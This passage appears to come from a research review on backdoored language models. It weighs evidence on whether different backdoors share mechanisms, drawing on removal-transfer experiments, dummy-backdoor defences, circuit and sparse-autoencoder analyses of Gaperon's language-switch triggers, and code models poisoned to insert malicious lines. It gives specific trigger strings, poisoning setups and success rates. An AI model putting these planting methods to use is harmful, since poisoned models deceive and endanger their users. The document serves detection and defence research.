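Suppose a model has only two components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.5 and 0.3. Before training against German or "BOB", both shifts are zero, so the distance is 0.8. If training against German shifts the components by 0.4 and 0.3, the distance falls to 0.1. If training against "BOB" shifts them by 0.1 and 0, the distance falls only to 0.7.

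In Llama-3.1-8B, every removal that suppressed the French backdoor ended with a CASD below 300. If the list has one entry for each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks, the average gap is less than about 0.28 per component. As the distance fell, the French backdoor kept working until a critical point, then failed abruptly. Other backdoors showed the same pattern. Training against other backdoors never brought the model close enough to the reference for "BOB", which is consistent with that backdoor's survival.

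The relationship between distance and ASR is strong overall. Bouger and colleagues measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if sorting the results by distance gives the same order as sorting them by ASR. The correlation was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the four Qwen and Llama models and 0.721 in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model.

The paper's main text calls the first four figures means, but its detailed results list three of them as correlations over all backdoors pooled. Pooling can inflate a correlation, because a backdoor that nothing else removes contributes many points with a high distance and a high ASR. Averaging the separate correlations for each backdoor gives about 0.9 for the two 8-billion-parameter models, but 0.66 for the small Llama and 0.73 for the small Qwen. Part of the drop comes from case backdoors that the two small models had barely learned.

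Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that similar internal changes cause the transfer. The activations at the last token depend on what the model is about to write. Any training that makes the model continue in English after the French trigger, by whatever mechanism, will bring those activations closer to those of a model without the French backdoor. A low CASD may therefore result from the suppression. The sudden drop in ASR isn't conclusive either, because the model always picks the most likely next token. The score for French words could decline steadily with no visible effect until an English word scores higher.

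CASD also does not measure the direction of a shift, so two removals that shift the same heads by the same amounts in opposite directions have a distance of zero. Bouger and colleagues describe CASD as a proxy for similarity between removals, and it seems more useful for tracking a removal than for identifying the components that two backdoors share.

### Planting a dummy backdoor in order to remove it

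Iwahana and colleagues designed a defence in which the defender plants a "dummy" backdoor and then removes it, hoping that this will also remove the attacker's backdoor. Most of the tests used backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

They first checked whether such backdoors have similar activations. They measured the trigger-activated change, which is the mean-difference direction at each layer, computed at the last token of the prompt. They used two triggers of each of three types: inserted strings ("BadMagic" and a random string), writing styles (the Bible and Shakespeare) and sentence structures. In the early layers, the similarity varied with the type of trigger. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as an inserted string and a style.

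All six triggers had the same objective, so these cosines can't show that backdoors with different objectives share anything. For a single behaviour, they match what both the shared-mechanism and reuse views predict, but fit the trigger-specific view badly unless the similarity comes from the answers.

Iwahana and colleagues examined that possibility in two small comparisons. In the first, they looked for prompts on which two triggers led to clearly different answers, and found only 4 among 99. The cosine similarity stayed high on those four. But in the example they print, one answer describes a script for creating fake accounts and the other starts writing it, so the model complied both times. Four such cases are weak evidence about whether the decision to comply accounts for the similarity.

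The second, more informative comparison used GCG, an existing attack that searches for a suffix that makes a model comply without changing its weights. On 16 prompts where all three methods produced closely matching answers, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the GCG attack. So similar answers don't fully explain the high cosines. But the difference could come from the form of the attack, since a GCG suffix is a separate string at the end of the prompt, whereas the backdoor triggers were single strings inserted at random positions and trained together in one run.

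To remove the dummy backdoor, they fine-tuned the model on 200 harmful requests containing "BadMagic", each paired with a refusal. They tried this on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, planting the dummy either together with the attacker's backdoor or afterwards. Across 18 combinations, the attack success rate of the attacker's backdoor fell from 52–93% to at most 7%. The rate also fell to 4% or less when a model had three unknown backdoors, and to 3% or less in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

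The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the defender plants the dummy after the attack. For comparison, it includes plain fine-tuning on refusals to harmful requests without a trigger.

| Attacker's trigger | ASR before defence | After plain fine-tuning on refusals | After removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespeare style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
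| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Plain refusal training isn't enough, so the dummy trigger must contribute something. It may give the training access to a mechanism that the two backdoors share, or it may help the model practice refusing harmful requests that contain something odd. One could test this by training the model on the same 200 requests with "BadMagic" and the same refusals, but without planting the dummy backdoor first. If this worked equally well, the dummy backdoor would be unnecessary. Iwahana and colleagues report no such control.

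Their results with a Bible-style dummy make the second explanation more plausible. Before they planted that dummy, a Llama model with only the random-string backdoor failed to refuse 86% of harmful requests rewritten in Bible style, compared with 5% of the same requests in ordinary wording. Evidently the rewriting either gets past the model's refusals by itself or garbles the request so that it no longer reads as harmful. Planting and removing the Bible-style dummy then cut the random-string backdoor's success rate from 84% to 0%. In this case, the defender was largely repairing a weakness that existed without any Bible-style backdoor.

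Learning to refuse can't explain the results on harmless prompts, where another set of backdoors made Mistral start its answers with "You are stupid". After Iwahana and colleagues removed a "BadMagic" dummy backdoor with the same behaviour, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 0.5% for a style backdoor and from 93.5% to 2% for a sentence-structure backdoor. But the dummy and the other backdoors all produce the same sentence, and the removal training penalises that sentence directly. The rates could therefore have fallen because the model became less likely to write the sentence at all.

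In a third task, two inserted strings each made the model give wrong answers to school maths problems. Removing the dummy backdoor raised Llama's accuracy on problems containing the unknown trigger from 2% to 70.5%, close to its 72% without a trigger. The backdoors did not produce a fixed sentence that could be suppressed, but the two triggers were of the same type.

### When the attacker's objective is unknown

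The defence is much weaker if the defender guesses the wrong objective for the unknown backdoor. When Iwahana and colleagues removed a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, the dummy's attack success rate (ASR) fell to 2% or less in all three models. The ASR of the unknown backdoor for harmful requests fell only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and stayed at about 83% in Mistral.

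They describe this as barely any reduction, which is true of Mistral but hardly of Qwen, where the ASR fell by 34 points, although Qwen's helpfulness score also dropped from 5.26 to 4.26 out of 10. There may be some transfer between these two objectives, but a defender couldn't rely on it. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different objectives, but they haven't tested this, and an attacker could choose from an unlimited number of objectives.

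*Plato's Form* (2026) proposes a similar defence that works on the weights. It trains pairs of models that differ only in whether their training data included a simulated backdoor, subtracts one model's weights from the other's, and condenses the differences into "prototype" vectors for cleaning other models. The paper reports better results than six rival defences. These results would be evidence that different behaviours share a mechanism only if the simulated backdoors included neither the attacker's behaviour nor the attacker's type of trigger.

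### Overwriting the attacker's backdoor

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, seem to have overcome this limitation. Their defence, Locphylax, assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. In their main example, the attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", makes a Qwen2.5-7B model begin its answer with "Aha". The defender plants two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both make the model reply "What can I say".

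While planting them, the defender adds a loss that pulls the activations for the two new triggers together in the last layer:

L_cluster = mean over trigger 1 of (‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²) + mean over trigger 2 of (‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²)

Here h is the last-layer activation for one triggered prompt, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for the two triggers. A second round of fine-tuning then teaches the model to give normal answers to prompts with the defender's triggers.

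For backdoors planted by fine-tuning on a film-review task, the defence lowered the average ASR from 96% to 5.9% in Mistral, from 95% to 2.9% in Llama and from 99% to 4.4% in Qwen. Fine-tuning on clean examples left it at 41% in Mistral and about 90% in the other two models. The defence also lowered the ASR of backdoors planted through weight editing and poisoned human feedback to between 0% and 8%.

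Lin and colleagues observed that after the defender plants the new triggers, the attacker's trigger clusters with them in the last layer. They suggest that different backdoors share characteristics in the model's final activations. But their own explanation suggests that these activations are similar because all three triggers now lead to the same answer. They say that the new backdoors overwrite the attacker's response, so that "Current year: 2024" also produces "What can I say". In the middle layers, the triggers still followed different and complicated paths.

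Their ablations suggest that the two sets of backdoors did not share a mechanism at first. In a model with a backdoor from poisoned human feedback, they disabled one attention head at a time by making it attend equally to all earlier tokens. Before the defender planted new backdoors, disabling a head in layer 5 cut the ASR by an average of 97%, and disabling one in layer 7 cut it by 19%. Afterwards, the figures were 22% for layer 5 and 96% for layer 7. In the Qwen model, the most important layer moved from 18 to 4, the layer that the new backdoors used.

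Lin and colleagues take this as evidence of shared pathways. The backdoors may share a pathway after the defender's training, but if the attacker's backdoor had used that pathway from the start, its critical layers shouldn't have moved. The defence seems to have created the overlap. The model learned to respond to short, out-of-place phrases with "What can I say", and began responding to the attacker's phrase in the same way.

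This may also explain why Locphylax worked across behaviours while the insult dummy did not. Iwahana and colleagues ran their test with different objectives by training both backdoors at once, so the model kept training on the attacker's response. Locphylax plants its triggers after the attack, when training no longer reinforces that response and it can be overwritten. Iwahana's group also saw some overwriting when they planted a dummy after the attack. In Mistral, adding the insult dummy cut a sentence-structure backdoor from 96% to 32% before any removal training began.

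### When a low success rate doesn't mean removal

All these experiments judge removal by the ASR, which can fall even though the trigger still affects the model. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* examines this problem in text classifiers. A common removal method, gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse at predicting the attacker's label y* on triggered texts. If p_k is the model's probability for label k and z_k is its logit, the gradient of the loss −log p_y* is

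p_y* − 1 for z_y*, and p_k for every other z_k

Moving up this gradient lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises the scores of all the others, including the wrong ones. In a classifier that sorts news into four topics, a trigger that used to produce "Sports" might then produce "World".

The paper's own method, TICU, trains the model to respond to each text in the same way with and without the trigger. It minimises

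L = L_clean + λ₁ · L_pred + λ₂ · L_rep + λ₃ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

L_clean is the ordinary classification loss. L_pred penalises changes the trigger causes in the predicted probabilities, L_rep penalises changes it causes in the hidden representation, and the last term keeps the weights θ close to their starting values θ₀. The method needs an estimate of the trigger, which it gets by looking for clusters of suspicious training examples.

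Its main measure is the gap between the model's accuracy on triggered texts and that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. TICU did better than the best alternative in 30 of 45 combinations of five models, three datasets and three attacks. For Llama 2 on film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger, TICU left a gap of 0.36 points, compared with 12.1 for the best alternative. But its gap was 31.7 points for Mistral on news with the same type of trigger.

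The paper doesn't test whether removing one backdoor affects another, so it offers no direct evidence of a shared mechanism. But its measure, a comparison with a model that never had the backdoor, would improve the transfer experiments. Bouger and colleagues count the French backdoor as suppressed whenever the model stops writing French, even if the trigger now produces German or nonsense. The comparison would reveal those cases.

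### Learning to ignore a type of trigger

Bouger and colleagues raise the most serious alternative explanation themselves. All their triggers are three rare words in the middle of ordinary text, so training a model to ignore one such sequence may have taught it to ignore any sequence of that form.

This would still be a kind of sharing, and it would help a defender who faces a similar trigger, but it would take place at the recognition stage. The French and lower-case backdoors could use entirely separate mechanisms after that stage and still fail together, because neither would receive a signal. A Bible-style trigger leading to the same behaviour would be unaffected.

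The control training can't rule this out, because its texts contained no strange sequences. A better control would train the model to continue normally after three rare words that had never been a trigger. If this also suppressed the French backdoor, then removing the German backdoor played no special role in suppressing it.

Some evidence suggests that recognition does generalise in this way. In Llama, Iwahana's random-string backdoor responded to "BadMagic" 33% of the time before anyone planted the dummy, compared with 5% for prompts without a trigger. In the agent experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the only consistent pattern was that backdoors never persisted when paired with another that had the same type of trigger.

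The table sorts the main results by what the known and unknown backdoors had in common.

| Backdoor removed, and the other one tested | Same type of trigger | Same behaviour | Effect on the other backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, then French (Bouger and colleagues) | Yes | Similar | Suppressed |
| Lower case, then French (Bouger and colleagues) | Yes | No | Suppressed |
| "BOB", then French (Bouger and colleagues) | Yes | No | Almost none |
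| String, then Shakespeare style, both for harmful requests (Iwahana and colleagues) | No | Yes | 93% to 7% |
| Insult, then harmful requests (Iwahana and colleagues) | Yes | No | 80% to 62%, 83% to 48%, none |
| "What can I say", then the attacker's response (Lin and colleagues) | Mostly | No | 95–99% to 3–6%, after overwriting |
| Positive tone with an emoji trigger, then French (Bouger and colleagues) | No | No | Noticeable |
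| French, then positive tone with an emoji trigger (Bouger and colleagues) | No | No | Little |

Learning to ignore a type of trigger could explain the first two rows, the maths result and much of what Locphylax achieves. It can't explain the transfer from "BadMagic" to Shakespeare style, because the two have no form in common. That transfer must come from either a later stage that the backdoors share or a general lesson the model learned about refusing.

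The explanation also fits poorly with the cases where transfer failed. The trigger for "BOB", "Toska Meraki Tartle", has the same form as the others, so removing it should have taught the model the same thing and suppressed French. Removing the insult dummy also left the backdoor for harmful requests largely intact, even though both used odd inserted strings.

The explanation could still hold if a model learns to ignore the trigger only when there is no easier solution. Removing "BOB" may require only making one sentence unlikely, without changing how the model treats rare words. With the insult dummy, the model may have learned to ignore "BadMagic" only in harmless requests, because no other requests contained it. Both accounts are plausible, but they make the explanation harder to refute, and neither paper tests them.

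Evidence for a shared mechanism requires transfer between backdoors that differ in both trigger type and behaviour. Only the last two rows provide such a test. Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive tone with ten owl emojis and left the French trigger unchanged. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. They attribute the weak transfer to the choice of pair, because when all the triggers were words, the positive-tone and French backdoors already affected each other less than, for example, the French and lower-case backdoors did. Even in this test the triggers are not completely different, since ten owls and three rare words are both strange sequences that interrupt a text just before the behaviour starts.

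## Whether backdoors reuse circuits the model already has

A removal experiment can show that two backdoors depend on something in common without identifying what it is. If it is a circuit that the model also uses when there is no trigger, reuse explains the result without assuming a mechanism specific to backdoors. To find out, researchers have to trace how a backdoor produces a behaviour and compare that with how the network produces the same behaviour without the trigger. The most detailed work of this kind uses the Gaperon models.

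### Gaperon as a test case

Godey and colleagues trained Gaperon in three sizes, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They included 25,600 poisoned texts in the training data for each of two triggers. These texts begin in English and switch to French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" or to German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". Each poisoned text appeared only once in training, yet the attack success rates range from 89.6% (German, smallest model) to 99.3% (French, largest model).

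Language switching is a good way to test whether backdoors reuse existing circuits because the model also writes French without a trigger, either after French text or when someone asks for a translation. Each triggered output can therefore be compared with French the model writes normally. The output is also easy to score by comparing the logits of French and English words or by running a language classifier on the text. Finally, the backdoors were inserted during pretraining, so there was no separate round of fine-tuning whose side effects could be mistaken for the backdoor.

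The choice also limits what the results can show. French makes up a large part of Gaperon's training data, so the trigger brings out something the model does readily, whereas a backdoor in a safety-trained assistant often has to bring out behaviour that training has suppressed. German makes up less than 1% of the data, so the second trigger is a poor replication of the first. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another open model family with a German trigger in its pretraining data, but the trigger didn't work reliably. They suspect that 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, were too few.

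The word "reuse" is also a problem because it implies that the French circuits came first and the trigger took them over later. In Gaperon, the poisoned texts were spread throughout pretraining, so the model learned French and the trigger over the same period. Experiments on the finished model can show that the two share components, but not which came first. Comparing checkpoints saved during training could show the order.

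### The heads behind a language switch

Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads that matter for each trigger and those that matter for each language, then counted how many heads matter for both. They took 1,000 English passages from after the models' training cut-off, split each into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

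To find the trigger heads, they gave the model an English context followed by a fake trigger, made of Latin words with the same number of tokens as the real ones. They then replaced the output of one head with its average output after the real trigger, and measured

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, one head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the French continuation. A large Δ means that this head alone makes the French word much more likely. To find the language heads, they did the same without any trigger, replacing a head's output on an English context with its average output on French contexts.

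They took the ten heads with the largest Δ from each list and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If X heads are on both lists, the index is

J = X / (20 − X)

Across the three models, each trigger shared between three and six of its ten heads with its own language (an overlap, J, of 0.18 to 0.43). In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French trigger shared five heads with ordinary French (J = 0.33), and the German trigger shared six with ordinary German (J = 0.43). For comparison, two natural languages shared up to eight.

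The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two lists of ten heads chosen at random would share about 0.1 heads on average. The probability that they would share five or more is below one in a hundred million.

This baseline assumes that every head is equally likely to make the list, which is doubtful. Both lists rank heads by their effect on the same French word, and heads near the end of the network may affect the next word more directly than earlier ones. The three heads that stand out on both French lists are in layers 27 and 30, and the model's layers run from 0 to 31. If, for illustration, only 30 heads could ever strongly affect the next word, two random lists of ten would share 3.3 of them on average. That would account for the lowest overlaps, but hardly for all of them.

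Comparing the heads' outputs gives better evidence. For each model, Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the strongest effect on both lists and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Between French and German, it was much closer to zero. A head that affected the next word only in a general way wouldn't separate the languages like this. In the 8-billion-parameter model, though, the value for French was only 0.37, so much of this head's output after the trigger differs from its output after French text.

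The poisoning did not create these heads. Gaperon has no triggers for Italian or Spanish, but it uses many of the same heads for those languages as for French and German.

### What happens without the shared heads

If the backdoor reuses the model's ordinary French circuits, removing those circuits should also stop the French trigger from working. Lasnier and colleagues removed the heads on both lists, a few at a time, and compared the rise in perplexity (roughly, how badly the model predicts a text) with the rise from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

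The prediction held for German. Without the shared heads, all three models got worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. The effect ranged from about 0.2 to about 50 points of perplexity and was much smaller in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the other two. Lasnier and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

For French, removing the shared heads had almost no effect in the two larger models, with or without the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the amount of French in the training data, which probably gave the models several ways to produce French. That is plausible, and because the models could still write ordinary French without the shared heads, the French test neither supports nor refutes the reuse view.

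Perplexity is also an indirect measure here. A model might predict a particular German sentence less well and still switch to German after the trigger, so these results don't show how often the trigger failed.

### The stretch where probes read English

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model and found that its signal follows a separate path before reaching the model's ordinary output components. They left out the German trigger because its results were too noisy. Researchers have therefore traced only the French trigger's circuit from end to end, but the best evidence that a trigger needs the model's language heads comes from the German trigger.

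The ten strongest of the early attention heads that assemble the trigger together account for only 20–25% of the effect. These heads seem to build each Latin word from its tokens and then combine the words, which would explain why the trigger still works after most changes of word order but not when its nine tokens are scrambled. The model favoured French words over English ones on 98% of prompts after the real trigger, compared with 12% after a scrambled version.

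Hardly any components between the early layers and the last one added to the signal, and no MLP block between layers 5 and 30 did. The attention heads in layer 17 accounted for about 22% of the effect on average, compared with 62% for the last MLP block. However, their share varied a lot between prompts, and disabling them did little to stop the trigger from working.

Kulumba and colleagues trained their French–English probes on 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes detected ordinary French text at every layer but not the trigger's signal, and this failure was clearest between layers 17 and 26. The researchers concluded that the signal lies at right angles to the direction that separates French from English.

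The paper's own checks undercut the geometric part of this conclusion. It estimates the natural French direction by subtracting the activation for each English sentence from that for its French translation and averaging the 30 differences. The average is a meaningful direction only if the differences point roughly the same way, which they did only in layers 0 to 5. For layers 16 to 29, the paper states: "There is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to." The experiments therefore show that these probes miss the signal, but not that the signal is orthogonal to a natural French direction.

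The probes may have failed for another reason. They learned to distinguish French text from English text, and a triggered prompt is English text with three Latin words at the end. In the middle layers, the probes may be detecting the language of the text so far, not the language the model is about to write. An English sentence followed by a plain request to continue in French might also register as English until the last layers. The route that Kulumba and colleagues call a detour would then be the normal one for any switch of language. Lasnier and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation, because their language heads come from French contexts, not from requests for French.

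### How the signal can be separate and the output shared

The two papers seem to disagree, but both can be right if they describe different stages of the same backdoor. One describes triggers that take over existing language components, and the other describes a signal that existing language probes can't detect.

Suppose a neuron in the last MLP block raises the scores of French words. It fires when

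n + t > 2

where n is the strength of the ordinary French signal and t is the strength of the trigger's signal, carried on a separate axis. After French text, n is 3 and t is 0. After the trigger, n is 0 and t is 3. The neuron fires both times and has the same effect on the output, yet a probe that measures n finds nothing after the trigger. Deleting the neuron stops both ordinary and triggered French. Deleting the t axis stops only the trigger, and deleting the n axis leaves the trigger working.

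Reusing the neurons that produce French would require little extra learning, because the model already needs them. To fit the poisoned texts, it only has to learn one more input that activates them.

If Gaperon works this way, a defender would do best to target the stage that carries the signal, because deleting the signal there would not necessarily damage the model's French. The right direction is harder to find at that stage. Antoun and colleagues tried to find it with sparse autoencoders.

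### Detecting a trigger and controlling the response

Antoun and colleagues distinguish two roles a feature can play. A detector fires on triggered prompts and rarely on others. Intervening on a controlling feature changes the model's behaviour, so ablating it stops the language switch or amplifying it causes one. A feature has to do both to count as part of the trigger's mechanism.

They calculated detectors' F1 scores on 5,000 triggered prompts, 10,000 translation examples and about 100 million tokens of ordinary pretraining text. They then tested candidate features on 100 prompts. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model for features from the attention-head output, the MLP output and the residual stream. "Steering" is the share of clean prompts that switched language when a feature was amplified, and "Ablation" is the fall in the share of triggered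 prompts that switched. The best scores in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

| Trigger | Where the features are | F1 | Steering | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
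| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All six rows have perfect detectors, but only the residual stream offers any control. Kulumba and colleagues' circuit explains why. By layer 15, the trigger's signal has been in the residual stream for several layers. The attention heads and MLP block at that layer can respond to the signal, but deleting their responses doesn't remove it from the residual stream.

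In the best French run, the model continued 89% of triggered prompts in English after ablation in the residual stream. With the same autoencoder, the figure was 97% for prompts with the German trigger. The ablation did not simply break the model, and it worked better than corrupting the whole final position, which sometimes made the model write nonsense.

Gradient attribution takes less compute and estimates a feature's importance from how sensitive the output is to it. In the last layer, two features that track French output ranked among the 20 most important on 92% of prompts. But steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them didn't stop the trigger from working. An auditor who relied on attribution would have picked the wrong features to edit.

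The best detector among the controlling features in the French run had 99.8% precision and perfect recall, so it can have fired on only about ten tokens of control text, even though that text included translation requests. A feature that belonged to the model's ordinary French circuits would fire far more often. Ablating the small set of features that includes this detector stops the trigger from working, so the carrying stage seems to depend on something the model hardly uses for anything else.

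Results from the autoencoders trained without any triggered text also suggest that the triggers did not use the ordinary language signal at this layer. The autoencoders' features could steer the model into either language, but their reconstructions lost most of the triggers' signal. If the triggers had used the ordinary signal, the reconstructions should have preserved more of their effect.

### Why German is easy to suppress and hard to produce

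Steering towards German failed in every row of the table, although ablation stopped the German trigger completely. Antoun and colleagues attribute the steering failure to the small amount of German in the training data, which may leave a single direction too weak to produce German output.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a single feature from an autoencoder trained without triggers steered the same model into German 93% of the time. More likely, the features found with triggered text carry only part of the signal. They might represent the presence of a trigger, for instance, while something else determines the language. Removing such a feature would stop the model from switching to German, but adding it alone wouldn't make the model write German.

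In the autoencoder with the best French results, the same feature, number 11807, is the top detector for both the French and German triggers. Because it responds to both, it can't by itself determine which language the model uses.

This is the closest thing in Gaperon to the common switch that the shared-mechanism view predicts, but the sharing is partial. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average Jaccard index between the two triggers' sets of detectors was 0.37, and in the smallest model the triggers had no detectors in common. Lasnier and colleagues found that the overlap in attention heads also grew with model size. The two triggers shared three of their top ten heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest.

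The two results for the smallest model are compatible because one head can write different vectors for different inputs. Counting shared heads can therefore overstate how similar two mechanisms are.

Larger models may well merge their triggers into a common representation. This would fit Bouger and colleagues' finding that removing either language backdoor from the 8-billion-parameter model also removed the other. But the two triggers are very similar, and feature 11807 might represent "a trigger is present", "change the language" or just "Latin after English text". The fake Latin triggers from Lasnier and colleagues' experiments would be a good test of the third possibility.

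### Why studies find backdoors in different places

Researchers looking for backdoors in other models have pointed to quite different components. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) identified MLP blocks in the early layers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers) to write abusive text after a three-word trigger. They then replaced the output of one block at a time with its average output on prompts without the trigger.

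Attack success was measured as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the output. This was only 0.29 before any replacement, so the backdoor was weak. Replacing the MLP block in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered it to between 0.13 and 0.19, and replacing the blocks in layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.12. Replacing the block in layer 5 made no difference, and replacing anything after layer 8 had no significant effect.

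Another of Lamparth and Reuel's experiments casts doubt on how fixed these locations are. They froze one MLP block during the poisoned fine-tuning, so that training couldn't change it. Freezing the block in layer 2 cut the success measure to 0.14, but freezing the one in layer 13, 16 or 22 worked just as well, although the ablations had shown no role for those layers. They expected freezing and ablation to give somewhat different results, because freezing part of a model changes how the rest of it learns.

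They also trained toy models with three layers and 338,000 parameters on sequences of positive and negative words, with one positive word as the trigger for negative ones. The best backdoors came from training only the word embeddings and the first MLP block, with everything else frozen. Since the later layers were unchanged from the clean model, the backdoor had to work by turning the trigger into something those layers already treated as negative. A backdoor can therefore rely entirely on existing layers to produce its output, at least in a model this small and with a behaviour this simple.

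Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, found the backdoor in attention heads instead. They used LoRA to plant three backdoors in both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One makes the model label "World" news stories as "Sports", one makes it give a fixed refusal to harmless requests, and one makes it comply with harmful requests. They pasted each head's average output on triggered prompts into runs on clean prompts, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the attacker's answer. Then they zeroed the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after.

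| Backdoor | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong news label | 100% to 10% | 92% to 31% |
| Fixed refusal | 100% to 70% | 100% to 91% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 76% to 4% | 79% to 54% |

This paper and its conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, both claim in their abstracts that removing about 3% of the attention heads reduces the attack success rate by over 90%. This is true of only two of the six backdoors. For the fixed refusal backdoor in Qwen, the reduction is about 9%.

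Yu and colleagues add up the average outputs of the 32 heads to get what they call a backdoor vector. Its effects were more consistent in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, subtracting the vector at the best layer cut all three attack success rates to less than 5%, and adding it to clean prompts produced the target behaviour between 48% and 85% of the time. Vectors made from random heads produced it at most 7% of the time, so the effect doesn't come from adding just any vector. In Qwen, the vector's control ranged from complete for the news-label backdoor to weak for the harmful-request backdoor.

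An independent replication, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, examined what the models wrote when they no longer gave the fixed refusal. Removing 32 heads from Llama reduced the exact sentence to 65% of triggered prompts, but about 99% of the answers were still refusals, many beginning "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". The heads seem to determine the wording of the refusal more than the decision to refuse. That decision may run through Llama's ordinary refusal circuits, as the reuse view would predict, but the replication didn't test this.

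Removing the heads also made both models answer ordinary requests less well and refuse some harmless ones. This suggests that the heads have other functions too, although setting any 32 heads to zero might have done similar damage.

Some of the disagreement about location comes from the methods. Yu and colleagues ranked only attention heads, so they could not have found a backdoor in the MLP blocks. Different methods also give different results for the same trigger in the same model. Lasnier and colleagues' most prominent heads for the French trigger include several in layers 27 and 30. In Kulumba and colleagues' analysis, the last MLP block and the attention heads in layer 17 account for about 84% of the effect, which leaves little for those later heads. One group measured the probability of a particular French word, starting from a fake Latin trigger, while the other measured the average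 score of a set of French words, starting from random noise.

But the results also depend on the model and the backdoor. Yu and colleagues used one method throughout, yet removing 32 heads from Llama nearly eliminated one backdoor and left another mostly working. The backdoor for harmful requests almost disappeared from Llama but kept more than two-thirds of its strength in Qwen. Lamparth and Reuel's study differs from the others in method, model and backdoor, so we can't tell which difference explains why they found their backdoor in the early MLP blocks.

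### Harmful backdoors

Gaperon's triggers partly reuse the model's ordinary circuits, but nobody has yet shown that harmful backdoors do the same. Lasnier and colleagues call this the key open question.

There are reasons to expect some reuse. A safety-trained model usually still has the knowledge to answer a harmful request, so a backdoor may only need to stop it from refusing. A backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests could even more obviously reuse the circuit that the model already uses to refuse harmful ones. The overlap between refusal backdoors and ordinary refusal directions is consistent with this. Lasnier and colleagues compared the components that the trigger needs with those the model needs without it for French, but neither result here includes such a comparison for refusing or complying.

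Some backdoors have no clear ordinary counterpart. A model that refuses after a trigger can be compared with the same model refusing a dangerous request, but there is no similar comparison for a model that writes "MY NAME IS BOB" after three rare words, unless one counts repeating a sentence on request. This may be why the fixed-sentence backdoors remained when Bouger and colleagues removed the others. If a behaviour has no existing circuit to reuse, training has to build more of the circuit from scratch, and the backdoor then has less in common with the rest of the model.

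## Evidence that backdoors are tied to their own triggers

The best evidence for the trigger-specific view concerns how a network recognizes a trigger. If a model responds to one phrase and ignores others that closely resemble it, some part of the network must distinguish that phrase, and a backdoor with a different trigger does not need that part. If components that control several backdoors have no effect on a new one, that also supports the view.

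### Comments and code structure as triggers

The sharpest contrast between triggers comes from an experiment published in July 2026 on CodeGen-350M, a small model that writes Python. The researchers used LoRA to train 61 variants, nearly all poisoned so that a trigger in the code made the model add a malicious line. Three of the eight triggers were comments like those programmers write, such as a note that the code has passed a security review. The other five changed the code's structure but not what it does, for example by renaming a variable or adding a check that always passes.

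The researchers measured how well models with several triggers kept them apart. Let M_ij be the share of outputs that contain trigger j's malicious line when the input contains trigger i. The Trigger Specificity Index is

TSI = (mean of M_ii) / (mean of M_ij over all i ≠ j)

With 5% of the training examples poisoned, a comment trigger produced its own line 89.3% of the time and another comment trigger's line 0.33% of the time, for an index of 268. The structural triggers produced their own lines 29.2% of the time and one another's 23.4% of the time, for an index of 1.25.

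The design of the test exaggerates this gap. The five structural triggers use only three malicious lines, so two pairs of triggers share a line. Whenever one of these triggers produces its own line, it also counts as producing its partner's. This affects 4 of the 20 mismatched pairings, so even a model that never confused triggers would score only 5 on the index. The researchers say the shared lines lead them to underestimate the confusion, but sharing inflates their estimate. The correction is small, though. If those four pairings match the 29.2% average, the other 16 average about 22%, and the index rises only to 1.33.

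The researchers also trained models on one structural trigger each and tested them on all five. The table shows how often each model added any malicious line.

| Trigger in training | Same trigger | The four unseen triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed variable | 58% | 42–50% |
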